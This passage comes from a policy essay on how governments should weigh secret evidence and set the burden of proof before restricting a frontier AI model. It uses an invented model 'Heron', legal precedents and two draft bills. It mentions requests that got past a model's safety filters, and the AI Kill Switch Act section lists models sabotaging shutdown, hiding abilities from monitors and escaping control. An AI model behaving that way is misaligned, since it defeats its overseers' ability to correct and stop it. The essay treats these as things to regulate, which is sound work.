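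Finally, the institute should let the developer reply before the order takes effect, because the developer knows things about Heron that the testers don't. It might show that two of the three exploits got through a filter that it had replaced the day before, and the institute could check that in an hour by resending the same requests.

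## How can evidence be tested if publishing it is dangerous?

To reply properly, the developer of Heron, the invented model, would need to see the 100 exploit tasks, the transcripts of Heron's attempts and the three requests that got past the filters. Without them it couldn't show that Heron had looked up an answer, or that the scoring program had counted a crash as an attack. But if the institute published everything, criminals would get dozens of working exploits and a guide to bypassing the filters. Later models might also find the answers online, which would ruin the test.

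Scientists and judges have faced the same conflict over bird flu and the hydrogen bomb. Their experience suggests asking which part of the evidence is dangerous and who could safely examine it.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Governments and developers often conflate four reasons for keeping a test secret. One is that the evidence contains an infohazard, true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

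| Reason | Example from a model test | What it can justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Infohazard | A working exploit for an unpatched flaw | The dangerous detail, until people can defend against it |
| Test security | The tasks and their answers | The tasks, until testers stop using them |
| Trade secrets | The design of a developer's filters | Technical details, from competitors and the public |
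| Classified sources | An informant's report that a foreign agency holds accounts | The source, and sometimes the finding itself |

The risk that a result will help someone do harm rarely justifies withholding it. Criminals learn little from reading that Heron solved 62 of 100 tasks, though it might help them choose a model. The main exception is a result that points to an unfixed flaw in a named product, which the institute can publish once the maker has fixed the flaw.

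Evaluators have a reason to hide test tasks even from the developer, which could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. That risk doesn't justify hiding the score, the computing budget or the number of attempts.

Trade secrets mostly belong to the developer, so a government can't cite them to justify withholding evidence from that developer. They are a stronger reason for withholding it if the institute compared Heron with a closed rival and holds confidential information about that rival.

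Protecting classified sources is the only reason that can sometimes justify withholding a result altogether, because a sentence about what a foreign agency did may reveal who was watching. But a test of a commercial model has no informant to protect. British and American institutes already publish similar scores, so officials would have a weak case for withholding one on the grounds that it reveals which abilities they worry about.

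### Bird flu: publishing the conclusion without the method

In 2011 two research groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish.

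The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended publishing the conclusions of two H5N1 studies without the data needed to repeat the experiments. It relied on expert judgement that the details could enable misuse and that the harm could be severe, and had no evidence that anyone planned to misuse the work. The advice wasn't binding, but both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

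The editors would consider omitting the data only if flu researchers and health officials could still get it. Four months later, the government was still looking for a secure way to share the data, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised papers. One author had clarified that the altered virus, like the natural one, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The board also heard a classified briefing and saw unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and evolving. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

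NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers did not immediately enable misuse and could help officials watch for dangerous strains. It also worried that withholding the data would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did immediately enable misuse, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon. Both papers were published later that year.

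One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* reports the letter, though Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. According to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), he also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless". Amy Patterson, the official who oversaw the board, denied trying to steer it towards any "right answer".

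The clarification showed that the people who ran the experiment knew things the board did not, which is a good argument for letting a developer reply before an order takes effect. The redaction plan depended on a secure channel that nobody had built. A government that plans to show hazardous test results only to selected experts needs to have the experts, clearances and secure computers ready before its first order.

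The board later listed four features that may justify limiting what scientists publish about H5N1:

- the work makes a virus more dangerous;
- harm could follow soon;
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
- misuse would require little more information and only readily available skills and materials.

These would also work for cyber evidence with small changes. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw in hospital software has all four features. Once hospitals have installed a patch, a countermeasure exists and there is little reason left for secrecy.

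### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The Department replied that parts of it were secret by law and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused.

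In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government had to show "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", and it relied on sworn statements from cabinet secretaries and the physicist Hans Bethe. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner, though he accepted that nobody could build one in a basement.

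The magazine's main defence was that publication would add little marginal risk. In an affidavit printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists supporting the magazine stated that the basic secret took up eleven lines. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. Others had suggested that Warren appoint such a panel, but he declined because it would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts". He decided the case on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined.

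Warren was swayed by the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the mistake could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". This is a reasonable way to think about irreversible harm, but a government can make the same argument about almost any alleged catastrophe, however weak its evidence, so a court that accepts it needs to examine the evidence more carefully. Warren did at least make a specific finding about what the article added to public knowledge.

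The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances and could read the secret statements. Morland and the editors refused clearances, because they would have had to promise not to publish. Their lawyers therefore couldn't tell them what the government's evidence was.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order. A researcher had found two government reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government agreed that one of them revealed all three key concepts, but said officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Warren refused, reasoning that the error had not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

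The order lasted until September, when a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out a bomb design as a hobby. The government dropped its case before any appeals court had ruled on the evidence, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that officials' statements to the court had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which readers could not otherwise have known. Similarly, if an order against an AI model describes a bypass, attackers learn from it that the bypass works.

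### Ways to test secret evidence

**Private review by a judge.** The simplest method is for a judge to read the secret evidence without showing it to the other side. American courts do this often. In *Ralls*, the wind farm case, the company had a right only to the unclassified evidence. But the judge hears only one side's explanation and usually lacks the training to question it. For example, a judge who read a transcript of Heron writing an exploit probably couldn't tell whether the model had cheated.

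Judges also sometimes decline to examine evidence that the government wants to keep secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the equipment.

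A lawyer with a security clearance can challenge the evidence but can't discuss it with an uncleared client, as happened in the *Progressive* case. This is a serious problem in a dispute about software, because the developer's engineers are most likely to notice a mistake. The government could also clear a few engineers, but clearances can take months and the government decides who gets one.

Britain uses special advocates, barristers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who can't see it. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and extended them to civil cases generally in 2013. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under anti-terrorism control orders must be told at least enough about the allegations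 to give their advocate effective instructions.

Secret evidence may turn out not to affect the outcome of a case. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in the bank's challenge and found that the secret material made no difference. The bank won in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling it out from other Iranian banks. The bank could make that argument from the public evidence, just as an AI developer can ask why an order does not cover equally capable models from its rivals.

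The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee linked him to al-Qaeda in 2001. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities must give a sanctioned person reasons specific enough to answer. They must then prove to the court that at least one reason is well founded. If they can't safely disclose the evidence to that person, the court can examine it privately and consider whether a summary would be enough. If they won't show it to the court either, the court must decide without it.

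Most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them, so he won. The main weakness of this method is that the authorities write the summary and can leave out whatever doesn't help them. It was also slow for Kadi, who waited almost twelve years for the final ruling.

**Cleared expert panels.** Experts can check technical evidence that a judge can't. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven people to review confidential safety claims in research papers. Members would be unaffiliated academics or staff of national AI safety institutes, serving fixed three-year terms. They would step aside if they had worked with the company in the past five years. The panel would log who opened which files and publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate.

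Few people are qualified to serve on a panel, and some of them work for the companies, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. The bird flu dispute suggests that whoever chooses the briefings can influence the panel. Warren's objection that a panel only adds more opinions is much weaker for AI, because a panel can run Heron again and see whether the exploit works, whereas nobody could build a bomb to check Morland's article.

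The best arrangement for a capability test is probably the *Kadi II* rule combined with an expert panel. The developer would get reasons it can respond to, and people who understand the test would check the evidence the developer can't see.

### The classified benchmark

The government has a good reason to hide the tasks in the classified cyber benchmark that the White House ordered in June 2026, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but argues that the government should publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and how the director decides. Publishing these would weaken security very little, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning, for example, that a model is covered if it completes half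 of a set of network attacks within a stated budget.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that decisions about who may use AI are moving out of open politics. Classifying a benchmark also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. The earlier problems with leaked answers and faulty scoring became known because testers reread their logs and published what they found. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's institute couldn't repeat an American test of an unreleased model.

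The government could solve much of this problem by releasing a practice set of retired tasks that resemble the secret ones. Developers could then check that the tests work as described and compare their own scores with the official result.

### Redaction rules

State AI laws address secrecy in documents that companies write about themselves. California's SB 53 lets large developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by letting state officials request a copy of a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. Later amendments brought the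 Act closer to California's.

Governments should follow SB 53's rule too. An official who withholds part of a test report could easily state which of the four reasons applies to each gap. But such a rule is weak unless someone independent reads the full text, because even an accurate public version can mislead.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, the AI evaluation group, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

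### What embedded evaluators can add

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic had shown it the private report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

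METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of this arrangement, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a trade-secret reason and has little to do with attackers.

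METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

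A statement about redactions takes little effort to write and is useful even when there is little to report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A government tester could attach the same kind of statement to every result.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. The evaluation group Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many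 safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors.

The Apollo Research and Transluce pilots examine whether models behave as their developers intend, so they won't show whether a model can write exploits or help someone make a virus. But a team already embedded in a company could quickly check a claim about its safeguards. In June 2026, such a team with the right expertise might have tested the disputed Fable bypass in a day or two and told both sides how far it went. For that to work, the team's agreement with the developer would have to let it report to a court or regulator without the developer's redactions.

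### Does secrecy hide weak evidence?

Critics can fairly object that officials will use secrecy to protect a bad case. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, spent years trying to find out why the US government had stopped her from flying in 2005, while the government fought to keep the reason secret. After a trial, a federal judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. Officials can also cite security to hide a political motive, as the California judge found in Anthropic's case.

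Some evidence would help attackers if it were published, so secrecy doesn't prove that the evidence is weak. An official who won't publish an exploit may just be careful, but deserves much more suspicion if they won't show it even to a judge or a cleared expert.

Three rules would make it harder to use secrecy to hide a weak case. First, evidence that nobody independent has examined should not count in the government's favor, as in *Kadi II*. Second, the institute should publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) of its tasks and scoring rules before the test. Anyone who later sees the file can recompute the code, which would be different if the file had changed even slightly. Third, each redaction should have an expiry date or a condition that ends it, such as the release of a patch. Officials are less likely to exaggerate if they know people will read the evidence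 within a year.

These rules work less well against political motives than against errors. A government can single out a model for restriction for political reasons and still have accurate test results for it. Publishing results for rival models would help most here, because it would show whether officials had treated similar models alike.

### A disclosure schedule for Heron

Suppose the government relies on the institute's second record, in which Heron solved 62 of 100 exploit tasks without cheating, the best downloadable rival solved 41, and three of 40 requests got past the public version's filters. The government also has an intelligence report that a foreign agency has opened accounts with the developer. The evidence could be divided as follows.

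| Material | Public | Developer | Independent experts | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order and its reasons | All | All | All | All |
| Scores, ranges, budgets and scoring rules, including the rival's | All | All | All | All |
| The 100 tasks | A few retired examples | 20 chosen at random | All | All, under seal |
| Heron's transcripts and exploits | A general description, then more once patches exist | All for the same 20 tasks | All | All, under seal, with the experts' report |
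| The three requests that passed the filters | The number only, until the developer fixes the gap | All, at once | All | All, under seal |
| The design of the filters | Nothing | Already has it | What they need, in confidence | Whatever the parties dispute |
| The intelligence report | A statement that the order relies on one | A summary specific enough to answer | Technical parts, for cleared members | All, in private |

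The developer gets the three requests immediately because it needs them to repair the filters. It can also see Heron's exploits for the 20 tasks without much added danger, since it already controls a model that can write them. The institute keeps the other 80 tasks hidden so it can reuse them.

Twenty tasks are enough for a useful check. If ten of the 100 had a flaw, such as an answer that Heron could find online, a random sample of 20 would include at least one flawed task about 90% of the time. Someone other than the institute should draw the sample, so that the institute can't leave out tasks it has doubts about.

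The intelligence report is the hardest item to share. The government might tell the developer that the agency used accounts registered to companies in two named countries, without revealing how it knows. The developer could then look for those accounts and close them, which might make the order unnecessary. If even that summary would expose an informant, the judge could read the full report in private, but should give it less weight because the developer could not respond to it.

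Suppose the developer finds that five of its 20 tasks have solutions online. The experts would then check the other 80 tasks for the same problem and rescore both Heron and the rival without the affected tasks. They could publish the new scores within days, and nobody outside the panel and the court would need to see the exploits.

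## How high should the bar be, and who should carry the burden?

Once the experts have rescored Heron and its rival, an official must decide whether the results are good enough to act on. With a high bar, the government will sometimes leave a dangerous model on sale, while with a low one it will sometimes take a harmless model away from hospitals and programmers. Researchers and companies disagree about which mistake is worse, but they often have different government actions in mind. Someone who wants a low bar for ordering a test may want a high one for ordering a recall.

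### The case for acting early

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can itself do harm. Their main examples are the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more research to delay regulation. They also think the evidence about AI is lopsided. Developers choose which results to publish, researchers tend to study whatever is easiest to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. A government that waits for good evidence will therefore neglect some risks because they are hard to study, even if they are large.

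Participants in Active Site's biological trial spent only eight weeks in the laboratory, but the whole project took more than a year. If officials had to wait for such a project to find a clear effect, they could not restrict any new model until it was out of date.

But most of the 15 policies that Casper and co-authors recommend would produce information. For example, developers would have to register their models, pay for outside risk assessments and report incidents. A company loses very little by registering a harmless model, but may lose a great deal if it has to withdraw one. The tobacco example is therefore a strong argument for a low bar when a government orders tests, but a much weaker one when it orders a recall.

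### The case for comparing first

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask anyone who claims that an open model is dangerous to provide evidence of its marginal risk. The claimant should name the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the model, show what risk the model adds, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state any assumptions. When they applied these steps to published research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, they found that research insufficient to establish marginal risk.

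Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks than control who has the technology, because control concentrates power in a few companies and tends to fail once the technology spreads. On this view, patching hospital software protects hospitals from every model, including ones that no government can restrict.

Requiring a comparison is reasonable for cyber capabilities, because official testers can now run the same tasks on several models within weeks. The requirement is more of a problem for biology, where a proper comparison is slow. It also works badly when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because the comparison may be finished too late to matter.

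### Laws that produce evidence

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) try to move past the debate over whether to wait for evidence by proposing laws that would help produce it. These laws would encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about safety, provide for tracking harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Narayanan is a co-author, and Bommasani also helped lead the earlier paper on marginal risk. People who demand evidence before a restriction can support a law that forces companies to supply it without contradicting themselves.

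The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, reaches similar conclusions. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and experience with other technologies as evidence, alongside harms that people have already observed. People can predict some harms without observing them first, such as the destruction of a city by a nuclear weapon.

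This is probably the least controversial position, and state laws such as California's SB 53 already reflect part of it. But it leaves open what an official should do about worrying results from a half-finished test the day before a release.

### Giving the government a veto

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency alone was no longer enough. He says Anthropic had earlier asked only for disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability has since resolved that uncertainty for cyber risk, and that the same may soon happen for biological risks.

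Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which an American agency inspects before they carry passengers. He proposes mandatory tests for models above a certain computing threshold, run by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests pointed to "unacceptable risks" in one of these areas. Amodei also insists on protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

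The Commerce Department used almost the same standard against Anthropic that month, since the export rule it cited also refers to an "unacceptable risk". Amodei's scheme would have required an outside assessment first, which is a real safeguard, but the word "unacceptable" is equally vague in his scheme and in the export rule.

The essay also leaves the burden of proof unclear. In one passage, Amodei wants the government to block models that don't meet high safety standards, which suggests that the developer must show that its model meets them. In another, the government acts if it determines that a model presents unacceptable risks, which suggests that the government must show that those risks exist. When a test is inconclusive, as many biological tests are, the model would be blocked under the first version and allowed under the second.

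OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let the outside evaluator stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### What critics of licensing object to

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It argues that the White House had created a licensing system that was voluntary in name only, and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. OpenAI had a similar complaint about the launch of GPT-5.6, which was limited to about 20 organisations. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, notes that outsiders could not see the list or apply to join it, and quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

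The Center for American Progress is more worried about favouritism. It imagines an administration that lets one party's national committee use the newest models before an election but refuses the other's, or that approves a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor's. Yet it accepts that the executive may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, provided the law requires disclosure and lets courts review the order. It also suggests that Congress might be able to overrule such an order.

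These critics mostly object to unwritten standards and secret decisions, which a good statute could fix. But even a fair licensing system would tend to protect the largest developers, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for months of mandatory tests much more easily than a new competitor can.

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

The disagreement becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Suppose p is the chance that the danger is real, M is the expected loss if it is, e is the share of that loss the order would prevent, and C is what the order costs. An official who only wants to minimise expected losses should restrict the model when:

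p × e × M > C

American negligence law has used a similar rule since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the accident it might prevent.

Suppose cutting off Heron's foreign users would cost $1 billion, including the harm to hospitals that lose a defensive tool, and that attackers would cause $20 billion of damage if Heron is as dangerous as the government fears. If the order stops all of that damage, the government should act when p is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it stops only a quarter, because most attackers get around it, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (0.25 × 20), or 20%.

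| Share of the loss the order prevents | Act if the chance of real danger is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | Never |

The usual civil standard, more likely than not, is right in this example only if the order prevents 10% of the loss. It is too strict for a more effective order. The last row shows that an order preventing less than 5% of the loss isn't worth issuing even if the government is certain that Heron is dangerous, so better capability tests can't justify it.

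M should include only the damage that attackers would do because they have Heron. If attackers without Heron would still cause $15 billion of damage with a rival model, M is $5 billion and the threshold for a fully effective order rises to 20%. An official could instead keep M at $20 billion and treat the switch to other models as a reason for a low e, but shouldn't make both adjustments.

*The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that a ban can at best delay the problem, because other leading models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year. A delay can still be very useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

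### What the formula leaves out

The formula works only if the official who fills in the numbers is honest. An official who wants to punish a company can choose a large M. If the feared loss is $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify a fully effective order costing $1 billion, and almost nobody can prove that the chance is lower. Raising the required probability doesn't help much if the same official estimates how likely the danger is. The best protection against abuse is for someone else to check the estimates.

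It also assumes that p is known. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Estimates about hacking have a firmer basis, since testers can measure exploits and companies record real attacks. Even so, an official might believe that p for Heron could be anywhere between 1% and 30%, a range too wide for a 5% threshold to help.

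The official could instead choose a cheaper measure. If an order to repair Heron's filters cost $50 million and prevented half the loss, the threshold would be 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 0.5%. The official could then act without settling whether p is 1% or 30%.

If officials restricted 20 models that each had a 5% chance of being dangerous, they would on average be wrong about 19. The 20 orders would cost $20 billion and prevent one $20 billion loss, so the government would break even. But if all 20 orders relied on the same faulty benchmark, every one of them could be wrong. A company that expected a recall after each alarming result would also have a reason to test less thoroughly.

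The risk from inaction can build up in the same way. Suppose officials review 30 models in a year and each has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Under the 5% rule they would restrict none of them, with a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of letting at least one dangerous model through. This is still the right choice in money terms, since 30 orders would cost $30 billion to prevent an expected loss of $6 billion. It looks much worse if the loss is a pandemic from which a country would not recover. Few people would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 trillion no worse than a certain loss of $20 billion, although the two are equal in expected dollars.

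### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government a time-limited emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

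Section 8 of the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

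The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" and no technical assessment. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent for that. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

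The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses no later than seven days after that decision. A developer that asks on the first day can therefore force the secretary to issue a final order or let the provisional one lapse by about day 38.

A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must also state in advance what would end the order, describe any repair that would remove the danger, and lift the order once the developer meets the conditions.

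Under these rules, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to give a preliminary basis for the June 2026 Anthropic order, list the conditions for lifting it and normally offer Anthropic a chance to repair the filters first. The bill would also have expressly allowed him to limit the order to particular users or uses.

Under the bill, Anthropic still could not have challenged the evidence for the June order in court. That order lasted 18 days, and the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary who lets every provisional order lapse, or withdraws it before day 45, might never have to defend one before a judge. However, the bill prevents the secretary from issuing a second provisional order against much the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

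After a final order, a developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. This is better than export control law, under which a developer can't get that review.

The publication rule has a similar gap because it does not cover provisional orders. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and must describe and justify any redactions. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, possibly with a classified annex, but the public might learn of an order like the one in June only from the company.

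The bill also gives the secretary a reason not to publish test methods. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", so a secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to publish methods within, say, 180 days, the deadline the bill sets for several other rules.

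Finally, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop an official from using a different law to avoid the hearing, but only if the official gives that ground or a court finds that it was a substantial part of the real reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same ground. The clause also doesn't cover smaller risks, so the government might need less proof to restrict a model that could cause $500 million of damage than one that could cause $2 billion.

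### What does "adequate evidence" mean?

At the hearing, the secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This clearly puts the burden of proof on the government, but the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only the burden of "justifying the order".

In government contracting, "adequate evidence" means information that supports a reasonable belief that a contractor did something wrong. Federal rules have long let an agency temporarily suspend a contractor on that basis, but the agency generally needs a preponderance of the evidence to exclude the contractor for longer. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest, and said it must be more than uncorroborated suspicion.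 A 45-day order resembles a suspension, so a court might well borrow this definition.

A government lawyer could instead argue for substantial evidence, which courts define as evidence a reasonable mind might accept as "adequate". A developer would point to *Charlton*, in which the D.C. Circuit held that whoever first finds the facts in a civil case needs at least a preponderance of the evidence. The choice of standard could decide a case in which an official is, say, 40% sure that all four links hold. That may be enough for a reasonable belief, but a preponderance requires more than 50%.

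The bill is even less clear about what the evidence has to prove. It requires a "material" risk but gives no number, so a hearing officer could set the threshold at a 10% chance of a billion-dollar attack or at a 0.01% chance. The word "imminent" adds little, because the bill defines it as "present or impending", and any dangerous model on public sale already poses a risk.

The definition deals with marginal risk only in part. The model has to provide assistance that is "not publicly available". The bill also excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", which roughly means a general-purpose AI. A developer could therefore defend itself by pointing to a library book, but perhaps not to a free Chinese model that gives the same answer. The developer would argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available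 too. Anthropic's main defence in June, that eight other models could produce the same attack demonstration, might depend on whether help from other models counts as publicly available.

The hearing itself has two further problems. The secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges it. The bill also requires the secretary to hand over everything behind the order, with no exception for classified material. Read literally, the bill bars the secretary from relying on an intelligence report without showing it to the company. That is close to the rule that secret evidence shouldn't count unless someone can test it, but officials would probably ask Congress to let them show such a report to a judge or a cleared expert instead.

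### The AI Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, avoids most of the trouble with predictions. The homeland security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
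- a model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

These incidents count only if they happen outside structured testing, so a capability evaluation can't trigger an order. Even if Heron wrote working exploits for all 100 tasks, the secretary couldn't act until one of these incidents had occurred. The second kind might cover an attacker's misuse of Heron, since the developer didn't intend that either, but only after people had died or lost $100 million.

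| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred |
| Can a test be enough? | Yes | No |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None |
| Burden of proof | On the secretary, at a hearing | Not stated |
| Developer's first remedy | A hearing, with the secretary's evidence | A petition, decided within five days |
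| Court review | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days of the order |

Proving that something has happened is usually easier than proving that it will. The evidence under an incident rule would also be better, because the bill requires the developer to preserve the model's weights and records once it receives an order. An incident rule could work well for a model that misbehaves in small ways before it does anything terrible. But it is a poor fit for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first incident could be the pandemic itself.

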